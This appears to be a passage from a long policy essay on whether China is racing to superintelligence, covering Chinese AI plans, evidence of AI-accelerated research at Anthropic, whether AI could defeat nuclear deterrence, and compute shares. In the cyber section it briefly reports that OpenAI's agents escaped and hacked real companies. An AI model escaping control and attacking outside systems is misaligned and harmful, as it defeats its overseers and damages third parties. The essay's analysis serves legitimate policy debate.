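Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree about what the United States should do, but both expect China to want superintelligence once it understands what the technology could do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes this in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. He argues that American companies are pursuing superintelligence while Chinese strategy puts long-term development first.

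*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him calling the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He thinks the existing race to AGI is mostly between US-based companies. *Against racing to AGI* expressed doubt in July 2025 that a race to AGI had begun.

Neither denies that China competes hard in AI. The dispute is about what China is competing for, and the Chinese government has published a good deal about its aims in AI.

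### What the policy documents ask for

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set out its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The headline targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and details everyday uses such as crop breeding, housekeeping and care for the elderly. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence. A follow-up policy for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), aims to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

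To meet these targets, the government mostly needs cheap, reliable models that thousands of firms can adapt, which helps explain its enthusiasm for open ones. A superintelligence confined to one guarded data centre would do little to raise adoption. The State Council also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source AI.

But the policy also calls for better AI chips, "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, new model architectures and more state investment. All of these would help a country both build superintelligence and put AI into factories, so spending on them doesn't show which of the two China wants.

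The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, comes closer to naming AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. In one phrase, the plan encourages exploring "development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

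Whether China's five-year plan calls for AGI depends on the translation. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI in the American sense or simply AI that is useful for many purposes. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, an online discussion, one participant points out that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Someone replies that a five-year plan matters more than the earlier plans because it sets the government's main priorities and usually affects promotions.

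Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, notes that the government's 2026 work report left the term out. She infers that Beijing considers general-purpose AI worth several years of research but not urgent. This is the most natural reading of the two documents together, because a government that expected superintelligence by 2028 would be unlikely to omit it from its programme for the year unless it was hiding its interest.

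The plan is still openly competitive. Chorzempa finds striking similarities with Trump's AI Action Plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and call for faster AI development. The Chinese plan uses military language about storming fortified positions and winning "the strategic initiative". Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expects China's planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces, and warns that their enthusiasm doesn't guarantee success. These documents describe China's goal as an economy that runs on AI and doesn't depend on American suppliers.

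### Beijing's account of the rivalry

Xi gave the Chinese government's position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of the speech, he said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. He asked how humans should "get along with thinking machines" and wanted AI to remain "always under human control". He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. MGR Online (2026), a Thai news site, read this as a response to American sanctions and export controls.

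Chinese state media make the complaint more bluntly. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and the public in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model. Xinhua, the state news agency, described US export controls as an attempt to "strangle" China's industrial development. It said R1 had shattered the "illusion" that a lack of chips could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate on their own. In this account, the United States is containing China in the name of national security, while China shares its technology with the world.

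Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and warned of a "new historical injustice" if they missed out on the technology. The day before his speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

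His speeches at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that November were mostly about growth. In Global Times' *Full text* (2026) of his speech to business leaders on the 18th, he called China a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, self-driving vehicles and drone delivery. In the *Full text* (2026) of his remarks to the other leaders the next day, he called AI an engine of growth and wanted countries to encourage its "broad application". He didn't mention AGI or superintelligence, though Trump used the latter term loosely at the same summit. Sky News Arabia reported that Washington tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China that week.

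Beijing's account has weaknesses. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips, and Chinese engineers who celebrated the model online also noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. Beijing also keeps complaining about US export controls, which it would have little reason to do if they had failed as completely as Xinhua claims.

China's commitment to openness may not last either. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks DeepSeek gives its models away because this makes commercial sense for a company short of compute. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep their models closed. A company with plenty of chips and a model well ahead of its competitors would have much less reason to give that model away.

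### Evidence that China wants more

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

The United States and China look much more alike when companies are compared with companies and governments with governments, which is fairer than contrasting American companies with the Chinese government, as critics of the race story often do. Liang's stated goal is much the same as that of the leading American developers. The Trump administration appears sceptical about AGI and cares more about keeping American technology dominant worldwide, as Ó hÉigeartaigh himself reported in The Wire China.

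According to Costigan, American debate about AGI mostly follows the predictions of company leaders, whereas Chinese officials tell companies what to concentrate on. Liang is free to talk about AGI as long as it doesn't become the country's only approach to AI. His ambition therefore shows what DeepSeek might do if it had the chips, but it isn't good evidence that the government would give him most of the country's chips.

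The state is certainly spending heavily. Sun reports that the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when government agencies compare bids, and that some data centres reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity if they use Chinese AI chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society adds that some large banks aim to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment.

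These sums show how much Beijing dislikes depending on American chips. They are weaker evidence of a plan for superintelligence, because a country that only wanted AI in its factories would also need chips that Washington couldn't cut off.

China's military plans are more worrying. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, in which the armed forces rely on AI and autonomous weapons. The AI Plus policy also includes a brief call to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". Much better drones and targeting don't require superintelligence, but Xi's speeches about growth and cooperation clearly leave out some of what China wants from AI.

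China also tries to obtain American technology. Anthropic attributes part of China's progress to smuggled chips and to training on the outputs of American models. Liu and Widder report that a US House committee has asked whether restricted chips are reaching China through Singapore. Beijing also guards its own knowledge. Reuters reported that the government had told leading figures in Chinese AI to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

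All this is consistent with a race, but also with a government trying to stay close behind the leader at low cost. China's aviation and car industries had reasons to acquire foreign technology long before anyone talked about superintelligence.

### Whether Beijing took over AI research

*AI 2027* forecasts that China's leader will commit himself to AI in mid-2026, order companies to share their research and start sending most new chips to one site. Readers can now check these predictions, but the merger of the best researchers isn't due until mid-2027.

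The commitment came more or less on time. The five-year plan discusses AI throughout, and Triolo calls AI "the organizing logic" for a broad transformation of industry. But there is little public evidence that the state has taken over the research.

Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, reads the plan as an attempt to give companies more power, because too many Chinese breakthroughs happen in state universities and institutes that have little contact with the market. The plan would give leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners, and to decide how to spend the money on state-funded projects. Sun says the state uses subsidies and government contracts to make the choices it prefers the cheapest ones, rather than directing firms to build specific models.

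The companies also still behave like competitors. By March 2026 Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers, had sold shares to the public, and Triolo expected Moonshot to follow. Investors would have little reason to buy shares in a company that was about to be absorbed into a national project. Moonshot released its own major model, Kimi K3, in July.

Beijing is trying to organise the country's compute, but its starting point is very different from the one in the scenario. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, says local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without considering demand. Chinese organisations also use shared cloud services much less than American ones (about 28% compared with 60%). As a result, many small data centres compete for a limited supply of AI chips. The government wants a national network that sends work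 to whichever sites have spare capacity.

A network of scattered sites is much less suitable for training one enormous model than the single huge data centre in the scenario. But under the plan, officials are also supposed to explore building very large clusters, which would be more suitable.

On the public evidence, *AI 2027* was right that Beijing would make AI a national priority but wrong that it would take over the research by mid-2026. Much of this evidence dates from March, and a secret project might not appear in it. But a government would struggle to hide the disappearance of its best-known AI researchers and most of its new chips for long. The premise that Beijing will mobilise is therefore half true, because it has mobilised to make chips and spread the use of AI, but apparently not to build one superintelligent system.

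### How talk of a race could create one

The worry that talk of an AI race is itself dangerous predates ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites 2018 work by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the risks of the race narrative. It argues that people who see AI research as a fierce competition will take fewer precautions and cooperate less, whether or not the competition is real.

Liu and Widder describe how claims about a race can reinforce themselves. Officials use them to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race exists. The clearest example they give is the chips behind DeepSeek's R1 model. Washington limited what Nvidia could sell to China, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, to comply. DeepSeek built R1 with it, and American officials treated the model's success as a reason for tighter controls.

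American officials also took R1's efficiency as a reason to build enormous data centres faster, although it could have suggested that they were less necessary. The model seemed to need only a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals used. Officials would presumably have taken a bad result for China as evidence that controls and spending worked, so it is hard to see what they would have counted as evidence against either.

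In the United States, the story of a race with China also weakens regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians in both parties oppose rules that might slow American companies down. It quotes a House Republican as saying "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

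Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that many of the people who promote the story can profit from it, through their investments or lighter rules. Transformer quotes one of them, the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation. An investor's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false. Chinese officials have interests too, since they would like foreign governments to see the controls as unfair and Chinese technology as safe to buy.

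More seriously, American talk of a race could change what China does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed, even if it isn't racing now. There is some evidence that China has reacted to American policy. Triolo notes that China's previous five-year plan, drafted before the sweeping American chip controls of 2022–2025, treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. The new plan puts much more emphasis on security and on ending China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

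The controls can't have created China's ambition, however. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* had already reported in 2019 that China claimed it would lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls probably made an old goal more urgent and pushed China to develop its own chips sooner.

The effect of talk about a race is also hard to separate from the effect of the export controls. Beijing would resent losing access to the best chips whatever reason Washington gave. But the talk may have helped produce the controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes reports that the Biden administration adopted them partly to beat China to AGI. If those reports are right, American officials' fear of a race led to controls that gave China a strong reason to build the chip industry it would need to compete.

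### How quickly China's aims could change

Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead can accept nearly all of this and still argue that China's current aims are a poor guide to its future ones. Xi could decide next year that superintelligence matters more than adoption, which would make the documents of 2025 and 2026 out of date.

If China decided to race, the government could order companies to share their research within weeks, and moving existing chips to a few large sites might take months. Making many more advanced chips would take years, because China would have to build and equip the plants. But if China had already built up chips, electricity and engineers for its factories, it could switch faster, so the AI Plus policy could shorten a later race even if nobody in Beijing intends it to.

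Foreign governments might also not notice the change. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is secretly pursuing superintelligence. Suppose the analyst also thinks China would be 60% likely to publish documents about farming and elder care if it were, and 95% likely if it weren't. Reading such documents should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 21%, because a secretive government could easily publish them anyway.

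The absence of a visible national project could be better evidence. To use invented numbers, if outsiders had a 70% chance of noticing a secret project, and a 5% chance of wrongly thinking they had found one when there was none, finding nothing should lower the estimate again, from 21% to about 8%. If they had only a 30% chance of noticing it, the estimate would fall to 17%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well American intelligence can see into Chinese AI companies, which public documents can't settle.

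Censorship might also offer a clue to Beijing's view of superintelligence. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its website was accessible in China, even though one of the scenario's endings describes a coup against the Communist Party. An article on two mainstream Chinese news sites summarised the timeline but left out everything about China. It isn't clear whether officials ordered the cuts or a cautious author made them. Consistent blocking of such forecasts, along with an official line on AGI repeated in every newspaper, would suggest that Beijing had begun to treat superintelligence as a security matter.

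If the US wrongly assumes that China is racing to superintelligence, it may frighten China into starting a race and give up safety rules unnecessarily. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries more about this mistake. Largely because he expects superintelligence to be decisive, Aschenbrenner worries more that the US may dismiss a real race and lose a lead it could have kept.

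## Would superintelligence give one state a decisive advantage?

Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Katzke and Futerman all reason from the premise that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. The premise combines three claims:

1. AI research speeds itself up, so a small lead grows.
2. Better AI quickly turns into military power.
3. That power can overcome a rival with nuclear weapons.

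The evidence for them is very uneven, and someone could accept one or two without the rest.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. The company said AI could not yet build its own successor without people. In July Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Opus 5, "not close to substituting" for its researchers. Anthropic has promised stricter security once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it had not reached that point.

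METR, an independent AI safety organisation, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic checking this and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR's best guess was that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

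This doesn't quite contradict what Anthropic said in August. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double. But the uncertainty is wide enough that AI may already have doubled the pace. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

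The speedup from AI looks smaller the more directly a measure reflects progress in the models. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and writing code faster doesn't make a long experiment finish sooner. Still, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

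These figures support the early part of *AI 2027* more than its critics expected. Aschenbrenner thought that algorithms supplied at least half of AI progress. If they supplied exactly half, and the contribution from compute continued at its old rate, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast to produce METR's overall speedup of 1.9 times. That is close to the scenario's threefold speedup in February 2027, but nothing METR found comes near the twelvefold speedup the scenario requires by June.

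A speedup also doesn't necessarily make a lead grow without limit. Suppose China follows the American path exactly, six months behind, so that its research also speeds up once its models are good enough. The table shows the American lead in months of progress at the pace before the speedup.

| Months from now | Lead if research speed doubles once | Lead if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
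| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 18 | 12 | 48 |

If China stays six months behind the US, a single doubling in the pace of research widens the gap in ability once, and the gap then stays the same. It keeps widening only if research keeps accelerating, and METR's data so far look more like a single acceleration around October 2025. There are hints of further acceleration, since METR found that AI's contribution was growing, and employees had reported only half as large a productivity gain a few months earlier. But METR studied one American company, and a comparison with China would need similar evidence from Chinese developers, who also use AI in their research.

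### From better AI to better weapons

A design for a better weapon has no military value until someone has tested it, manufactured it in quantity and trained people to use it. The political scientist James Fearon stresses these delays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Even if AI worked out how to make drone swarms highly effective, a government would still have to set up factories and reorganise its forces, which takes thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and know different things.

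Suppose a new weapon takes three years to design, one to test, two to manufacture and one to introduce into the armed forces. If AI cut the design time to a month and changed nothing else, the total would fall from seven years to just over four. A rival six months behind would field its own version about six months later. Until then, only the leader would have the weapon, though probably in small numbers.

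Aschenbrenner responds that AI would speed up the other steps too, because robots would build factories that build more robots. This could eventually make manufacturing much faster, but people would have to build the first robot factories at ordinary speed. Testing a new kind of weapon is also hard to rush, because a simulation is only as good as the data behind it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, expects armed forces and economies to need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely.

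There is little public evidence of armed forces adopting AI. In December 2025, the US defence department launched GenAI.mil, which gives its employees AI tools. Foreign Affairs argues that humans must keep control of nuclear early warning until engineers can prevent AI from inventing patterns or falling for deliberate deception. Armed forces can adopt AI quickly for paperwork, where mistakes do little harm, but they have good reason to be much slower with the systems that would matter most in a nuclear war.

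Using a new technology early can still help a state win battles. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. He thinks the largest military gains from AI may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends on politics and organisation as well as software. The country with the best model may therefore not adapt best. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) similarly treats a state's ability to adapt as one of the main things AI could change, alongside deterrence and national resources.

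### Cyberattacks, where the delay is shortest

Cyberattacks don't require factories, so an advantage in AI could become a military advantage much sooner in cyberwarfare than elsewhere. Jim Mitre of RAND warned the US Senate of a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so effective that the victim couldn't launch a cyberattack in return, though it might still have its missiles.

AI is clearly getting better at hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its published cyber tests, some of which involve finding or exploiting flaws in widely used software. These are Anthropic's own tests, but OpenAI's escaped agents had already hacked real companies in July, which shows that AI can also hack outside test environments.

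Disabling a nuclear command network is much harder than breaking into a company. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. An attacker would probably need lasting access to the network, which the defender might detect. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real network, because that might look like the start of a nuclear war. A replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit.

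Damage to communications is also likely to be temporary. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be most useful for buying time to destroy missiles and submarines by other means. Fearon concedes that a country could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least briefly, if its AI blocked every enemy intrusion while disabling the enemy's command systems. If both sides have similar AI, he expects cyber weapons to make attacks less tempting, since neither could be sure its own equipment would work.

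### Stopping every warhead

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear warheads left after an attack and fires them all at the attacker, whose defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that they stop all 100 is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one warhead gets through.

The attacker could improve its odds by destroying more of the warheads before launch. If its victim started with 400, destroying 75% would leave 100, destroying 95% would leave 20, and destroying 99% would leave four. The table shows the chance that at least one gets through.

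| Chance of stopping each warhead | 4 left | 20 left | 100 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 4% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |

Even an attacker that destroyed 99% of the arsenal and intercepted 99% of the surviving warheads would have about a 1 in 25 chance of suffering a nuclear explosion. That is a terrible risk to take for a stronger position in the world, though a desperate government might be tempted.

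These calculations assume that interceptions are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make another more likely. But one clever decoy or software fault could defeat the whole system. If a defence worked perfectly 99% of the time and failed completely the other 1%, each warhead would still have a 99% chance of being stopped. The chance that any of the 100 warheads landed would fall from 63% to 1%, but in that 1% of cases all 100 would land.

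An attacker would struggle to tell which kind of defence it had, because nobody can test a system against a full nuclear attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to be certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Fearon doubts that AI could even give a reliable probability of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no trial run.

Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles, as evidence that missile defence can work. At that rate about three missiles would get through, which is an excellent result against conventional explosives but would be a catastrophe if they were nuclear. Intercontinental missiles are also much faster than the ones Iran fired. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North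 Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

### Finding the weapons first

Weapons on submarines are the hardest to destroy before launch. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to find all of them at the same moment. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If it escaped and launched them all, a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead would still have an 87% chance of letting at least one through.

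AI could help find submarines and mobile missile launchers by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. The United States was already quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the defender can respond by, for example, playing recordings of submarines underwater, hiding mobile launchers under netting, and building fake ones. These measures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

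Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the strongest recent case that an attacker could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. He argues that nuclear forces have been safe because countering them costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leading country could then afford radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival without similar AI would still pay the old prices for every new silo or submarine.

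Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration. If AI eliminated both expenses, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold saving, it would also have to remove most of the cost of making and launching the rockets. Pimpale thinks this is possible because much of the price of components covers engineering. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can sell for over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

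His missile defence example requires an even larger saving. In it, AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and adding cheap decoys would make defence the more expensive side again.

Time matters as much as money. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons can protect a state without comparable AI only temporarily, because it will eventually fail to safeguard them fast enough. This is plausible if one country stays far ahead for decades. But satellites and interceptors take years to build, and the rival would see many of them go up. It could respond by dispersing its forces or developing weapons that missile defences can't stop. Russia is already working on a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon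 points out that a government could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's country.

Killing the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order their commanders to fire back if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were killed.

Superintelligence might invent something that nobody has thought of. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he argues that if people may credit AI with any power they like, racing for it makes no sense, because no government could be trusted with it. He proposes asking what even a superintelligence couldn't do, such as break the laws of physics or predict a general's private coin toss.

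Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive against a nuclear power therefore looks weak. Such a short lead would probably be decisive only with an extremely fast intelligence explosion and a cyberattack or unknown weapon that needed almost no testing or manufacture. A lead of many years is more worrying, particularly if the other side does little to protect its forces.

Nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade a nuclear power or overthrow its government. They are less useful for defending distant interests, where the outcome depends on which side would accept a greater risk of nuclear war. A country with much better AI could win many of these disputes without being able to disarm its rival.

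### Why a false belief could still be dangerous

A government needs to be almost certain that a disarming strike would work before launching one, but a rival that fears such a strike needs much less certainty to start preparing for it. If China's leaders saw a 5% chance that American AI would make their nuclear forces useless within ten years, they could easily decide to order more warheads and put their missiles on higher alert, even though those odds would be far too low for Washington to risk an attack.

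Pimpale expects governments to respond in these ways before anyone has built the weapons they fear. They might also prepare to launch as soon as their sensors indicated an attack. A submarine-launched missile on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving very little time to discover that a warning is false. Handing more of the decision to computers would save time but add new ways to fail. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are more likely to use AI in such dangerous ways when they doubt their ability to retaliate.

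American statements can add to the fear. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei may see this as a peaceful outcome, but a Chinese general could reasonably read it as a plan to make China's nuclear forces irrelevant.

China's leaders may not see things this way. Mueller suggests they might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. But he argues that the risk of an attack depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do, and outsiders know little about what China's leaders believe.

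Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because each side would know more about the other's capabilities. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes developers careless about safety and security. His objection is strong, since rivals in a hurry also have more reason to hide what they are doing, and Kreps's argument depends on their being open.

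Fearon recommends that governments make their nuclear forces harder to destroy, which they can do without winning the AI race. Hiding submarines better or protecting communications threatens nobody. Building more warheads also makes retaliation more certain, but the other side may see it as preparation for a first strike.

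## How large the American lead is, and what chip controls do to it

A lead of several months probably wouldn't let the United States disarm China, but it limits how long American developers could pause without falling behind. According to Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one index, American companies have made every frontier model since 2023. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

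### What the tests measure

A seven-month lag means the best Chinese model scores about as well today as the best American one did seven months ago. CAISI, the centre for testing AI models at NIST, the US standards agency, found a similar gap of about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. An extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91% (NIST, 2026).

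The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. But in joint tests in July, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the latest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI 2026).

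Both results can be true, because a large difference in ability can mean a short lag when models are improving quickly. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. It also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace eight points would take nearly seven months, so the closed models must have improved unusually fast just before the comparison. These figures compare open and closed models rather than strictly the two countries, though CAISI (2026) judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

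The figures that make the countries look almost level come from a different kind of test. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, puts it at around 3%. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one had 1,464, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

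The percentage means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any change in people's preferences. A 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but many everyday questions are too easy to reveal a difference between two good models.

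Developers' own figures are also flattering. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so the outside tests are better evidence. But those tests mostly cover released models, and a company may have better ones it hasn't released.

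Most careful estimates still put the American lead at four to eight months, which leaves room to disagree about what to do. Trump calls the United States "way ahead". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that many of them worry about Chinese strengths, real or exaggerated, that have little to do with frontier models.

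### Counting chips

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, explained why it expected China to stay close with far fewer chips. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. But the American chips were divided among several companies. Google, probably the largest owner, had about 15% of the world total, and OpenAI had 5–10%. The Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1%.

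If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips, a single project would have 10% of world compute. The group expected the leading American company to have 15–20% by 2026–27, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. It forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028.

The balance now looks much more lopsided. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If other countries still have 10% of the total, China has about 5%. The table repeats the group's calculation with this 5% share, keeping the forecast of 15–20% for the American leader, and adds a case in which six Chinese companies split the country's compute equally.

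| | 2025 estimate | With a 16-to-1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States' share of world compute | 75% | 85% |
| China's share | 15% | 5.3% |
| Leading American company | 15–20% | 15–20% |
| Chinese project with two-thirds of China's compute | 10% | 3.5% |
| American leader compared with that project | 1.5–2 times | 4.3–5.7 times |
| One of six equal Chinese companies | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| American leader compared with that company | 6–8 times | 17–23 times |

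A national project would therefore help China much less than the group assumed. Even if Beijing pooled every AI chip in the country, the American leader would have roughly three to four times as many. There is little public sign that Beijing has pooled them, so the last row is probably closer to the current situation.

Spending gives a rough check on the new ratio of 16. The AI Futures Project estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were reportedly spending a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Their money bought about 16% as much compute. For 2026, Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion in capital spending by the largest American cloud companies and $102 billion by their Chinese counterparts. With the same price penalty, the American spending would buy about twelve times as much. Capital spending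 also pays for things other than AI chips, so this doesn't confirm the new ratio, but it suggests that the old ratio of five is too low.

The American lead might be longer than half a year if China couldn't distil American models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a 16-fold advantage in chips would then give the United States a lead of about 13 months. According to Heffernan, the institute thinks distillation closes roughly half of that gap.

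The estimate also implies, roughly, that each doubling of the chip ratio would add a little over three months to the lead, since sixteen is four doublings. This assumes that every doubling counts equally, which nobody has shown.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can also reuse methods that American companies have already proved, and train on the same specialised data more cheaply. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's "homegrown" capabilities from those it derives from the United States. They argue that, for anyone who wants to slow AI down, the gap after a slowdown matters more than the gap today.

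China might also make up for missing chips with more researchers. The AI Futures Project thinks a Chinese advantage of two to four times in research talent would make little difference, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. The group seems to underestimate the effect. If the same relationship held for small increases, four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast. Its better argument is that China may not have such an advantage, because American companies recruit from the whole world. But more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of them are staying there to work.

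### Four years of chip controls

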